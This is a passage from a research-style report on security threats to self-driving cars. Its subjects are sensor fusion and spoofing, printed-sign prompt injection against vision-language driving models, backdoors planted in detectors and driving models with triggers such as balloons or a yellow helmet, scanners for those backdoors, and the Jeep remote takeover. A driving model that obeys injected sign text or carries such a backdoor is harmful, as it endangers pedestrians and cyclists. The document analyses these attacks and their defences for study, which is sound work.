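A second sensor would make a miss one hundred times rarer. But now suppose that one cause, such as heavy rain, makes both sensors miss 0.1% of the time. Each still misses 1% in total, so its separate misses make up the other 0.9%. The chance that both miss is then about

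$$0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011 = 0.11\%$$

Only a tenth of each sensor's misses have a common cause, yet the car misses about eleven times as many people as it would if all misses were independent. If every miss had a common cause, the second sensor would detect no one the first had missed.

Multiplying the sensors' miss rates also makes little sense when an attacker can choose when a sensor fails. If an attacker blinds the lidar while a person is crossing, the chance of missing that person rises from 0.01% to the camera's 1%, provided the software brakes on the camera's evidence alone.

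Cao and colleagues removed lidar points from 100 recorded pedestrians, left the camera images unchanged, and tested three models that combine camera and lidar data.

| Fusion model | How it combines the sensors | Pedestrians found without the attack | Pedestrians found with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | The camera selects an area and the lidar locates the object in it | 73% | 4% |
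| AVOD | The model merges features from both sensors | 80% | 3% |
| Autoware | Camera and lidar detections must overlap | 63% | 0% |

The pedestrians were still visible in the camera images, but none of the models could compensate for the missing lidar points. A car with a separate camera-only check might still have braked. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, similarly describes how hiding objects from lidar can lead to a collision in systems where lidar dominates the fusion, but only if the attacker can sustain the attack at close range.

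The thermal tests show the reverse problem, where fusion accepts an object that only one sensor detects. When Bhupathiraju and colleagues added imprints of false pedestrians to thermal images, two models that also used ordinary camera images still reported a person in up to 56.4% and 69.7% of cases. One of these models can favour the thermal image on the assumption that the ordinary camera sees poorly in bad light. This is sensible at night, but the system then relies most on the thermal camera when the ordinary camera is least able to correct it. The heat source also reduced the two models' average precision for real pedestrians, which is measured from 0 to 1, by 0.80 and 0.31, although the paper's abstract gives a loss of 45% for fusion models.

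An attacker may not need a separate attack for each sensor. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) questioned the assumption that nobody can attack all the sensors at once. They designed a single physical object to escape detection by both camera and lidar. An object's shape determines both how it looks in a picture and where laser pulses strike it, so one shape can make both sensors fail. The object hid itself rather than a person nearby, so it would endanger the people in a car that ran into it more directly than pedestrians.

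*SoK* (2026), another survey, goes further and claims that attackers exploit the redundancy meant to make vehicles safe. Its evidence includes a simulation that combines infrared light with false lidar points. This supports the view that consistent false evidence can get through sensor fusion, but it doesn't show that a car with several sensors is easier to attack than a car with one, because the attacker still has to deceive two sensors consistently.

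### Braking on one report or on agreement

The table uses invented figures to compare three rules for how many sensors must report an obstacle before the car brakes. It assumes that each sensor misses a person in 1% of checks and reports a false obstacle in 0.1%, that all errors are independent, and that the software makes one check a second.

| | Either of two sensors | Both of two sensors | Any two of three sensors |
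|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a person, no attack | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.03% |
| Misses a person, one sensor blinded | 1% | 100% | 1.99% |
| Brakes falsely, no attack | 7 times an hour | Once in 280 hours | Once in 93 hours |
| Brakes for a false obstacle planted in one sensor | 100% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Braking when either sensor reports a person protects pedestrians best, but the car would brake for nothing every eight or nine minutes, which would make it unusable. An attacker could also easily make it stop suddenly. Requiring both sensors to agree almost eliminates false braking, but an attacker can then hide a person by blinding just one of them. Even without an attack, a car that requires agreement misses nearly twice as many people as it would with one sensor.

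Requiring the camera and lidar to agree can help against attacks that create false objects, but it can make attacks that hide real objects more effective. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that fusion filters out simple false lidar objects because nothing in the camera image matches them. The same requirement caused Autoware's fusion model to lose every pedestrian when the lidar points disappeared.

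The low miss rate that makes the two-of-three rule look like a good compromise in the table depends on the third sensor failing for different reasons from the other two. Fog could affect a camera and a lidar together, and radar has too little resolution to replace them fully. Engineers can also vary the response instead of choosing a single rule. For example, the car could slow gently when one sensor detects a person and brake hard when a second sensor does too. Gentle slowing makes a false alarm less dangerous and gives the other sensors more time. But any wait before hard braking uses up stopping distance, as Uber's one-second delay did in Tempe.

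## Printed text that gives orders to a driving model

Some driving systems use vision-language models that can read the words on signs, posters and vehicles. This is useful at a closed road or a diversion, but the model may also follow a written order that someone shows it. In tests with general-purpose models, such signs often made the models decide to drive on instead of stopping, even when they had correctly described the people or obstacles ahead. None of these tests used a production car, and manufacturers differ in how much control they give a language model.

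### How words in the scene become instructions

A vision-language model receives images together with a prompt, the written request from its developer or user. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write its output as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

where $I$ is the image and $p$ the prompt. Two components, $f_v$ and $f_t$, convert the image and the prompt into numbers in one shared representation, and a language model, $f_l$, produces the answer from both. Nothing in this design reliably marks some words as an order from the operator and others as part of the scenery. Training can make the model favour the prompt, but that is only a tendency.

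Chatbots have the same weakness when they read web pages or e-mails that contain hidden orders, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that such attacks can probably never be ruled out completely, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

The problem is harder on the road, because a car ought to obey some of the words it sees, and nothing on a sign proves who put it up. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) imagine the same instruction to turn right in three places. It guides the car to safety beside a roadblock, is irrelevant on a car park's sign if the car is going elsewhere, and could be an attacker's trap near a cliff.

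Unlike the altered stop signs in the sticker experiments, these signs work because the model reads them correctly. In one of Burbano and colleagues' examples, a model braked to avoid pedestrians and other vehicles. After the researchers added a sign to the image, the model chose to turn left where people were crossing and gave the traffic signals as its reason. It still identified the pedestrians, so a test of detection alone would not have revealed the danger, as with the Tempe crash.

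### The CHAI experiments

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) calls CHAI the first academic study of such attacks on robots and vehicles, although *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (2024) had already examined the use of written text to attack driving models. In CHAI's threat model, the attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software but can put a printed sign or a display where the camera will see it. With a display, the attacker could wait to show the text until a particular person is on the crossing.

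This is a black-box attack, but it assumes that the attacker can send the model test images beforehand and knows the prompt it receives. Assuming the prompt is known favours the attacker, because a manufacturer might keep it secret.

As with the toy turtle, the search was for a single design that would work across many views:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i^{t}\big]$$

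Here $\pi$ describes the sign's wording and appearance, $g$ adds the sign to image $I_i$, and $y_i^{t}$ is the answer the attacker wants. The sum counts the images for which the model $f$ gives that answer. In the first stage of the search, a language model proposed short phrases and received feedback on how well each had worked. In the second, a random search varied phrase and appearance together, gradually concentrating on the more successful combinations. Neither stage needs gradients, so the attacker needs only black-box access to $f$.

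The main driving test used DriveLM, a research agent that shows a vision-language model six camera views and asks it a series of questions, such as which actions could cause a collision, before the model chooses an action. The researchers ran DriveLM with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, without training either further for driving. They picked scenes from real street recordings where a wrong action could cause a collision with a pedestrian or vehicle. GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer in 81.8% of trials on the images used in the search.

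The researchers also printed signs for a small robotic car in a university corridor, with a second robotic car blocking its way. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer in that test and on street images not used in the search.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
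| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL gave the same answer a third of the time without any sign, so the sign's effect was much smaller than 51.3%. A car that relied on this model would be dangerous even without an attack.

Burbano and colleagues describe the results on new images as transferability, but those results don't show that a sign made for one model would work on another. For the robotic car, they designed the signs for each model separately.

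The search improved the attack, but simpler signs also worked fairly often. In DriveLM trials where the attacker wanted the car to drive on, the full method succeeded against GPT-4o 84% of the time. Signs showing first-stage phrases in plain lettering succeeded 66% of the time, and signs showing a random first-stage phrase with an optimised appearance succeeded 58% of the time. Some signs failed completely until the researchers changed the colours, and the researchers don't yet know why appearance matters so much.

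### What the success rates leave open

The 81.8% figure comes from questions about still images. A moving car would query the model repeatedly, so a later answer might correct a bad one. But a car waiting at a crossing would keep the sign in view, and a single wrong answer might be enough to start it moving. *ICR-Drive* (2026) recommends closed-loop simulation over fixed sets of questions because errors can build up over a drive.

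The robotic car makes the test more like real driving, but the obstacle was another robot, and the researchers made sure no people were present. They evaluated photographs from the robot's camera, so the rates probably measure commands to move rather than collisions. For the comparison without an attack, they removed the object that carried the sign instead of putting harmless text on it, so the difference includes any effect of the object itself.

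GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the words mattered. In one, the model identified the other robot and the risk of a collision but recommended moving forward because the sign implied that doing so was safe. However, a model's explanation does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

In the study's clearest closed-loop result, a simulated drone always landed on the safer of two roofs without the attack, but a misleading sign diverted it to the hazardous one in 92% of runs. Such a sign can therefore affect a whole system that follows the model's choice, though the result doesn't show how often one would misdirect a car.

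### Tests on newer models

Chang and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly on image editing and household robot tasks. They added text to an image and measured whether the model's plan shifted from the user's instruction towards that text. In one comparison, GPT-4o followed 8% of misleading texts and 65% of helpful ones, such as warnings. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts but only 3.7% of the helpful ones, although it could read them.

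GPT-4o's 8% is much lower than its rate in CHAI, but the tasks differed, and the text here conflicted with an explicit instruction from the user. GPT-5's apparent resistance would also have a drawback in a car, which has to respond to genuine warnings. In Chang and colleagues' two driving examples, an unprotected model obeyed an order to turn printed on a billboard and ignored a road-closed sign.

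*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tests 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, for use in wearable devices. Models with stronger reasoning were not necessarily more resistant, and the attacks worked best when the model had to make a judgement or give directions. In the navigation task, the paper counts an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the text in the scene. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts any output containing the attacker's target word as a success, so a model that quoted the word to reject it would apparently count as fooled.

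Research has also begun on models built for driving. *ReasonBreak* (2026) examines weaknesses in Nvidia's Alpamayo, which writes out its reasoning before producing a path. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), the component that produces the path uses both that reasoning and visual features from the cameras. A sign that changed the reasoning could therefore influence the steering, though the visual features might outweigh the reasoning. *VLADriveBench* tests this link by replacing the reasoning inside the software, which an attacker can't do with a printed sign alone.

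### Language models in cars on the road

In February 2026, a source at a self-driving company said that no production car was controlled by a vision-language model alone (Ismail, 2026, *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*). Mobileye, which supplies driving systems, told Ismail that the attack would matter only to a system that relied entirely on a vision-language-action model. Both have a commercial interest in saying so, but their claims fit the published descriptions of some systems.

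In Waymo's robotaxis, the vision-language model is only one of the inputs to the decoder that plans the path. The separate validation layer is also AI-based, according to Waymo (2026), so it could make mistakes too.

A driving model can be called "vision-language-action" without reasoning in words. The Chinese carmaker XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation model in September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen Becomes XPENG's First Customer for VLA 2.0 Intelligent Driving System* (2026) reports that this model goes from camera images to driving decisions without an intermediate language step. A sign therefore can't corrupt a written chain of reasoning, but the model might still respond to words if it learned to do so in training.

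Volkswagen's ID.UNYX 08, in production in China since March 2026, combines this model with a language model in the cabin, according to Centrum.cz's *Volkswagen nechává digitální mozek aut pro Čínu dodávat Xpeng*. The driver still has to supervise the car.

XPENG is connecting the two kinds of model more closely. Its chairman, He Xiaopeng, said that a new function in the G9L would interpret a driver's vague requests and could send driving instructions directly to the vehicle (每日经济新闻's *何小鹏：G9L将搭载“VLA+VLM舱驾一体”功能* (2026)). XPENG (2026) describes a newer design in which a slower vision-language layer plans tasks and a faster layer turns visual input into actions. A language model can give driving instructions in at least one announced car, but it is unclear whether words outside the car could trigger them.

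Researchers had already found in 2024 that the user of a driving language model could override its refusals. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* argues that safety work has focused too narrowly on chatbots.

### Separating observations from instructions

Burbano and colleagues propose several defences, including text filters, further training and mathematical guarantees, but they tested none of them. They also doubt that a car could require proof that a sign is genuine. This might work for a household robot that can recognise its owners, but a car may have to follow a handwritten sign from a road worker it has never seen before.

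Removing all text is not a good solution either. When Chang and colleagues filtered out every visible instruction, GPT-4o followed neither misleading nor helpful text. They therefore split the work into three model calls. The first lists the words and symbols in the scene, the second judges whether they are a legitimate warning or an attempt to change the task, and the third makes the plan.

For GPT-4o, this reduced the success rate of plain misleading text from 7.8% to 1.1% in the image-editing tests, and raised the share of helpful text the model followed from 56% to 99%. When the researchers left out the second call, Gemini's rate of following misleading text rose from 5.5% to 36%, apparently because copying the words into the prompt gave them more influence. Labelling text as an observation is therefore not enough if the planning model can still follow it.

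The judge is also a language model, so an attacker could design text to fool it. Chang and colleagues argue that fooling both the first call and the judge would be harder, but the tests did not include text designed to fool both. The extra calls also take time. If each call took half a second, three would take 1.5 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 21 metres in that time.

### A planner that can veto

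Instead of deciding which signs to trust, a manufacturer can limit what any sign can make the car do. A separate planner could reject every path that comes too close to a tracked object, whatever the language model's reason for proposing it. In simplified form, it would accept a path only if

$$\min_{t,\,j} \; \lVert c(t) - o_j(t) \rVert \ge d$$

where $c(t)$ is the car's planned position at time $t$, $o_j(t)$ is the predicted position of object $j$, and $d$ is the required distance. The rule doesn't involve any text. It suits the cases in CHAI particularly well, because a legible sign doesn't hide the pedestrian from the sensors.

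If a sign makes the model propose driving into an occupied crossing 80% of the time, and the planner independently misses the pedestrian 1% of the time, the car would drive on in 0.8% of cases. But if the planner relied on the same language model to decide whether the path was safe, the sign could cause both to fail, and the figure might stay close to 80%.

Mobileye uses a similar arrangement, in which one component proposes a path, a second checks it, and a third supplies an alternative if the check fails. The company illustrates this with a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar on whether to brake. A vote on whether an obstacle exists wouldn't stop this attack by itself, since all three sensors might detect the pedestrian while the language model's output still sent the car forward. The check on the proposed path is more useful here. Mobileye also gives less weight to a new sign that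 other cars haven't followed, but this would also discount a genuine sign at new roadworks until other cars had followed it.

A veto on collisions doesn't prevent other harms. A sign could still make a robotaxi stop for no reason, or send it the wrong way down an empty one-way street, unless the planner also checked traffic rules. The veto also depends on detecting the pedestrian, so an attacker who combined a sign with a hiding attack might defeat it. It is still probably a better way to protect pedestrians than training the language model to recognise every malicious sign, because it can work even when the model is fooled.

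## Driving models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears

A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen object or pattern, called the trigger, is in view. In published tests, one backdoored model recommended accelerating towards people holding balloons, and another caused a planner to continue driving as if a delivery rider in a yellow helmet weren't there. Researchers measured these failures in the models' outputs, not in moving cars. Of all the attacks on recognition, backdoors come closest to targeting particular people, because the trigger can be something that distinguishes a group or an individual.

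### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described an attacker with two aims. The model has to work normally on ordinary inputs, because a customer will reject it if its accuracy on a set of test images falls below a target. When the trigger is present, the model has to give the output the attacker has chosen. In simplified form, the attacker looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise

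$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, x \oplus t,\, y^{*})\big]$$

Here $x \oplus t$ is an input with the trigger $t$ added, $y^{*}$ is the attacker's chosen output, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues use "poisoning" for attacks through the training data and "evasion" for attacks on the input of a finished model. An evasion attacker has to use whatever pattern the search produces, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the trigger first and trains the model to respond to it, so the trigger can be an everyday object.

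An ordinary accuracy test measures only the first term. Suppose the trigger occurs in one street image in 100,000 and a developer tests the model on 10,000 images. The chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 10% ($1 - 0.99999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095$). If one did, the error would lower the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which would give nobody a reason to investigate it.

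A backdoor doesn't have to reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues trained a model that misread more than 99% of handwritten digits when the trigger was present. Its error rate on ordinary digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a model trained without the backdoor.

### The stop signs in BadNets

Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in Faster R-CNN, which they trained to find American road signs and sort them into stop, speed limit and warning signs. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a sticky note and placed on the sign.

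| | No backdoor | Yellow square | Picture of a bomb | Picture of a flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on ordinary signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with the trigger labelled as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The averages would probably satisfy a customer. Accuracy on speed limit signs is more suspicious, since it fell by 12 percentage points with one of the triggers. A customer who checked each class separately might notice the drop but still wouldn't know its cause.

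In a physical test, the researchers stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used a single photograph, and no vehicle acted on the label.

One of the sign-detection networks contained groups of units in a late layer that responded only when the trigger was present, so training had in effect built a trigger detector into the network.

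Customers often retrain a model for their own purposes, so Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored model on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Its accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs was then 74.9%, compared with 72.7% for a model without a backdoor. With the trigger, accuracy fell to 61.6% for the backdoored model and 70.2% for the clean one. The backdoor had survived retraining but was much weaker. Strengthening the backdoor reduced accuracy with the trigger to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary signs was only 68.3%, and a customer might have rejected the model for that.

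### Making people vanish from a detector

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors that affect how detectors find people. They used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 with general photo collections, and the trigger was a small pattern added to the test images. In the hiding attack, 55% to 80% of the boxes around people vanished, meaning their confidence scores fell below 0.5. The same pattern hid fewer than 5% of objects from models without a backdoor, so it was not simply covering them up. The detectors' overall accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 10%.

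The attack that makes the model detect a person who isn't there worked better than the one that hides a real person, succeeding at 95% to 98% of the triggers. Chan and colleagues explain that the first attack only requires the model to memorise the trigger, while the hiding attack also requires it to learn to cancel out a person's features. *DETOUR* (2026) describes a backdoor that can cause either error with a single trigger anywhere in the image.

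*BadDet+* (2026) cites evidence from Doan and colleagues that digital triggers like those in *BadDet* work poorly in physical scenes. Other researchers have therefore used real objects as triggers. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), the first physical trigger for a detector was a T-shirt, and in follow-up work on detecting people, the detector missed the person wearing the shirt.

Lidar models can have backdoors too. *Mirage* (2026) describes one that makes the model miss pedestrians and cyclists, with a trigger that a pedestrian could wear like a backpack. The backdoored models were less accurate on ordinary scenes in every setting compared, so this attack does not fully achieve the first aim.

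### BadVLMDriver and instructions to accelerate

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes BadVLMDriver, an attack in which the attacker supplies a vision-language model that another company builds into its driving system. The researchers planted backdoors in two general-purpose models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and used a traffic cone, a football, a balloon, a rose and a fire hydrant as triggers. Depending on the version of the attack, the trigger made the model recommend sudden braking or sudden acceleration.

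The attack success rate ranged from 57% to 90% on recorded street images with the object added digitally. In the best-known result, LLaVA-1.5 output an instruction to accelerate suddenly for 92 of 100 real photographs of people holding balloons.

That figure measures only the model's text output. The test did not include a planner to turn the instruction into a path, or a moving car. A planner that can veto instructions might reject this one, as it might reject one prompted by a misleading sign.

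Ni and colleagues also measured false activation, the share of images without the trigger that still produced the dangerous instruction. They report a rate of 0.3%, but their main table lists 1.1% for the same model, trigger and behaviour. If a car's system queried the model once a second and the answers were independent, 0.3% would mean about eleven false instructions to accelerate every hour, and 1.1% about forty. Test drivers would probably notice even the lower rate, although they might mistake the instructions for ordinary errors.

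Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor. The original LLaVA-1.5 scored 79.83% on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, and the backdoored versions scored between 79.55% and 79.68%.

### Backdoors in newer driving models

Later research has tried less obvious triggers. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti and text in other languages, and claims an average success rate of 90% with no false activations on DriveVLM-Large, a vision-language model for driving. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) attacks end-to-end driving models in simulation, using a pattern in how nearby vehicles move as the trigger. This leaves no unusual object for an inspector to find, but someone has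 to drive the other vehicles in that pattern.

The study most relevant to pedestrians and cyclists is Shuai, Xie and Zeng's *BadDreamer* (2026). It attacks a world model, which predicts how the scene ahead of the car will change over the next moments. A separate planner uses that prediction to choose the car's path. The attacker supplies some of the world model's training video but can't alter the planner or its training data.

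The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet. When the rider appeared, the backdoored model predicted a clear road, and the planner usually kept going when it should have slowed or stopped.

| Model | Test object | Vanishes from the prediction | Planner drives on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | Yellow-helmeted rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Backdoor | Yellow-helmeted rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
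| Backdoor | Rider in blue clothes | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| Backdoor | Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

These figures apply when the rider is visible in all four video frames the model receives. When some test scenes showed the rider in fewer frames, the combined rate fell to 64.8%.

The backdoored system also did better than the clean one on ordinary scenes. Its predicted images were closer to real ones, and the planner's path error was 33.8, compared with 37.2 for the clean system. A developer using these scores to choose between the two would have picked the backdoored one.

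Shuai and colleagues measured planned paths rather than collisions because the planner's output was never used to move a vehicle. They tested a single open-source system that used only a front camera. It is also unclear how many scenes were used to calculate the percentages. An appendix lists 28 for the main experiment, but 92.5% isn't a possible share of 28, so the researchers may have used more scenes or run some repeatedly. The gap between 12.5% and 86.2% is large enough to be meaningful despite considerable uncertainty about the sample.

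### Who could plant a backdoor

The studies assume attackers with very different amounts of control.

| Possible attacker | What they control | Basis for the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Part of the training data | Tests on detectors by Chan and colleagues and on a world model by Shuai and colleagues |
| Labelling contractor | The labels, but usually not the images | Inference from the tests with altered data |
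| Provider of a pretrained model | The whole training process | Tests by Gu and colleagues and Ni and colleagues |
| Insider at the developer | Possibly the data, the training and the tests | Inference from all of these tests |

A provider of pretrained models has the most freedom among outsiders because the customer sees only the finished model. Gu and colleagues found in 2017 that people often obtained pretrained models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a backdoored one. Carmakers now buy driving models from other companies, as Volkswagen does from XPENG, so the supplier in BadVLMDriver is a realistic business partner. However, a company that sells driving software would have a lot to lose from sabotaging it.

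A data supplier has less control, and the customer can inspect the data. But checking the labels isn't enough, because some backdoors, including the one in *Mirage*, work even when every label is correct. A labelling contractor would probably have a harder time than a supplier, because a contractor who can't alter the images can only use objects already in them as triggers.

An insider may be the hardest attacker to stop, because someone who can change the training data might also know which tests the company runs, or influence them. Someone else could achieve the same result without taking part in training by replacing the model after the car is sold.

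The researchers planted the backdoors themselves in all of these experiments. The results show what an attacker with the right access could do, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone would have that access and want to use it.

### Triggers that single out people

A backdoor can be triggered by something people already wear or carry, whereas an adversarial shirt needs a specially designed pattern. The attacker doesn't have to be present, because every car with the model would react to the trigger wherever it appeared.

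Researchers have shown that a model's output can depend on a particular T-shirt, a balloon in someone's hand, or a delivery rider's yellow helmet. The helmet comes closest to marking a group, since it could identify people who do a certain job. These results only partly support the inference that a backdoor could make real cars hit members of a chosen group. For that to happen, the trigger would have to work outdoors, the other sensors and checks would have to fail, and the car would have to be going too fast to stop in time.

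The control tests in *BadDreamer* also suggest that such a backdoor would be imprecise. Suppose cars encounter ten riders in blue clothes for every rider in a yellow helmet. At the measured rates, the combined failure would affect an average of 0.86 yellow-helmeted riders and 2.46 riders in blue, so about three quarters of the riders in danger would be outside the chosen group. Some riders would be in danger even without a backdoor, because the clean model also failed with 12.5% of yellow-helmeted riders.

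Targeting one individual would be harder still. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a face 15 centimetres wide spans about four pixels at 40 metres and less than eight at 20 metres. Even with four times the focal length, it would span only 15 pixels at 40 metres. A driving model is therefore unlikely to recognise a chosen person's face early enough for a backdoor to matter. An unusual coat or bag would be easier to recognise, but the person might leave it at home, and other people might own the same one.

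The attacker could also give the trigger to the victim. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a girl who receives a red balloon before crossing the road. As with an adversarial shirt, the attacker couldn't control when a suitable car arrived. Physical triggers also affect every target indiscriminately once they are in place, according to *FIGhost* (2025), which looks for triggers that an attacker can switch on and off. A remote trigger would let the attacker control the timing, but somebody would have to be near the road to operate it.

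### Finding a backdoor before the model is used

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can look for side effects of the backdoor. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, used the many candidate boxes that a detector produces before it removes duplicates. In a clean model, the share of candidates in each class roughly matches that class's share of the training data. Planting a backdoor tends to disturb this match, even on images without the trigger. Their method, DistScan, computes

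$$D = \mathrm{JS}\big(\hat{B} \,\|\, \hat{R}\big)$$

where $\hat{B}$ contains the class shares among the candidates, $\hat{R}$ contains the shares in the training data, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, DistScan flags the model.

In tests on 288 models, DistScan's average accuracy was 97%. It identified 204 of 216 backdoored models and rarely flagged a clean one. ODSCAN, an earlier scanner that works by trying to reconstruct the trigger, classified every model as clean. It is designed for small triggers that change one class into another, but these backdoors disrupted the detection of everything in the scene.

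The 97% is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on the same models. They also kept only backdoors that almost completely disabled the detector when the trigger appeared. On 360 more models with other attacks and architectures, the mean AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

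DistScan may be much less useful against a backdoor that hides only some people, such as those in one kind of clothing, because the overall share of "person" candidates might barely change. Nobody seems to have tested this. The method also needs accurate figures for the training data, which a malicious supplier might not provide, and it doesn't work on models that have no candidate boxes, such as the vision-language model in BadVLMDriver. Theorists have also constructed backdoors that provably escape every efficient test.

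### Catching the trigger on the road

A developer can also check each image while the detector is running. Chan and colleagues' Detector Cleanse blends pieces of other objects into each detected box 100 times and measures the uncertainty of the model's class predictions. This uncertainty tends to be unusually low or high when the box contains a trigger.

For the hiding attack, the method at its most accurate setting appears to have missed 18% of the triggered images and flagged 4.8% of the clean ones. The published rates are 9.0% and 2.4%, but they fit the published accuracy of 88.6% only if both are shares of all 1,000 test images, half of which had triggers.

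Either false alarm rate would be a problem in a car. At ten frames a second, a 2.4% rate would produce a false alarm about every four seconds, and a 4.8% rate about every two. The method would also add a lot of computation, since an image with 20 boxes requires 2,000 altered versions. It may be more practical for checking recorded drives, where speed matters less and a person can look at the flagged images.

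### Removing a backdoor by retraining

A developer who suspects a backdoor can train the model further on clean data, but the results are mixed. After Chan and colleagues retrained their detectors on a clean photo collection, the trigger still made them miss 51% to 63% of people, compared with 57% and 80% for the same type of attack before retraining. Backdoors that changed every object's label to "person" were much easier to weaken, with success rates of around 14% after retraining.

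Ni and colleagues had more success with LLaVA-1.5 and the football trigger. The attack success rate generally fell as they used more clean examples, and with 3,000 it reached zero in some cases. They consider this impractical for companies that rely on other firms' models, because it takes almost as much work as adapting a clean model. That seems too pessimistic for a carmaker, which can easily collect 3,000 street images and would have to adapt a general-purpose model to driving anyway.

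The two studies used different models, data and attacks, so it is hard to tell why retraining worked so much better in one. Newer methods such as *ODPure* (2026) try to remove backdoors from detectors more directly. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether any of these methods has worked. Chan and colleagues had planted the backdoor themselves, so they could show the model the trigger and find that it still missed half the people.

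## Changing the software of vehicles already on the road

Someone who can replace a car's software doesn't have to fool its sensors or tamper with the training of its models. This kind of attack became widely known in 2015, when two researchers remotely took control of some functions of a moving Jeep and the manufacturer recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Researchers have since found ways into other connected cars, including several made public in 2025 and 2026. None of these cases involved software that recognises pedestrians or plans a path around them, so the danger to pedestrians is inferred from the functions the researchers did reach.

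### The Jeep takeover

From 2010 onwards, several researchers showed that someone who could send messages on a car's internal network could affect its physical systems. Critics objected that an attacker would need close physical access to the car. In response, Valasek and Miller remotely took control of some functions of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee, as they describe in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015).

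Andy Greenberg, a journalist at Wired, was driving the Jeep on a highway when the two researchers disabled its transmission. He restarted the car, took it to an empty lot and let them continue. There they cut the brakes, and the Jeep slid into a ditch while he pumped the pedal, according to his account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015). At low speeds they could also stop the engine or brake abruptly. They could steer only in reverse and below a certain speed, PBS reported. A year later they had more control over the car, but the attacker had to be sitting in it, according to Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016).

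The Jeep was an ordinary car with a human driver, and its computers rarely needed to steer. An autonomous vehicle's computers have to steer, accelerate and brake at every speed, so an attacker with similar access to one could probably do more than Valasek and Miller did.

### The recall

Fiat Chrysler's American company, FCA US, had known about the weakness since January 2014, when an outside firm found it in a security test, according to a chronology that FCA US (2015) sent to the regulator. The radio accepted outside commands without checking who had sent them. The company began building improvements into new cars in July 2014 but did not offer them to existing owners until July 2015, 18 months after the test and five days before Wired published Greenberg's article.

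FCA US had planned to send owners a letter about the update. On the day the article appeared, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked for a formal safety recall instead. The company agreed, although it did not accept that the weakness was legally a defect and knew of no case outside research. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,416,903 vehicles and a potential risk of injury to "any other individual" near an affected vehicle, which would include pedestrians. The company also stressed that the attack had required extensive knowledge, a long time and physical access to a vehicle. Presumably it meant access while developing the attack, since the researchers controlled Greenberg's Jeep remotely.

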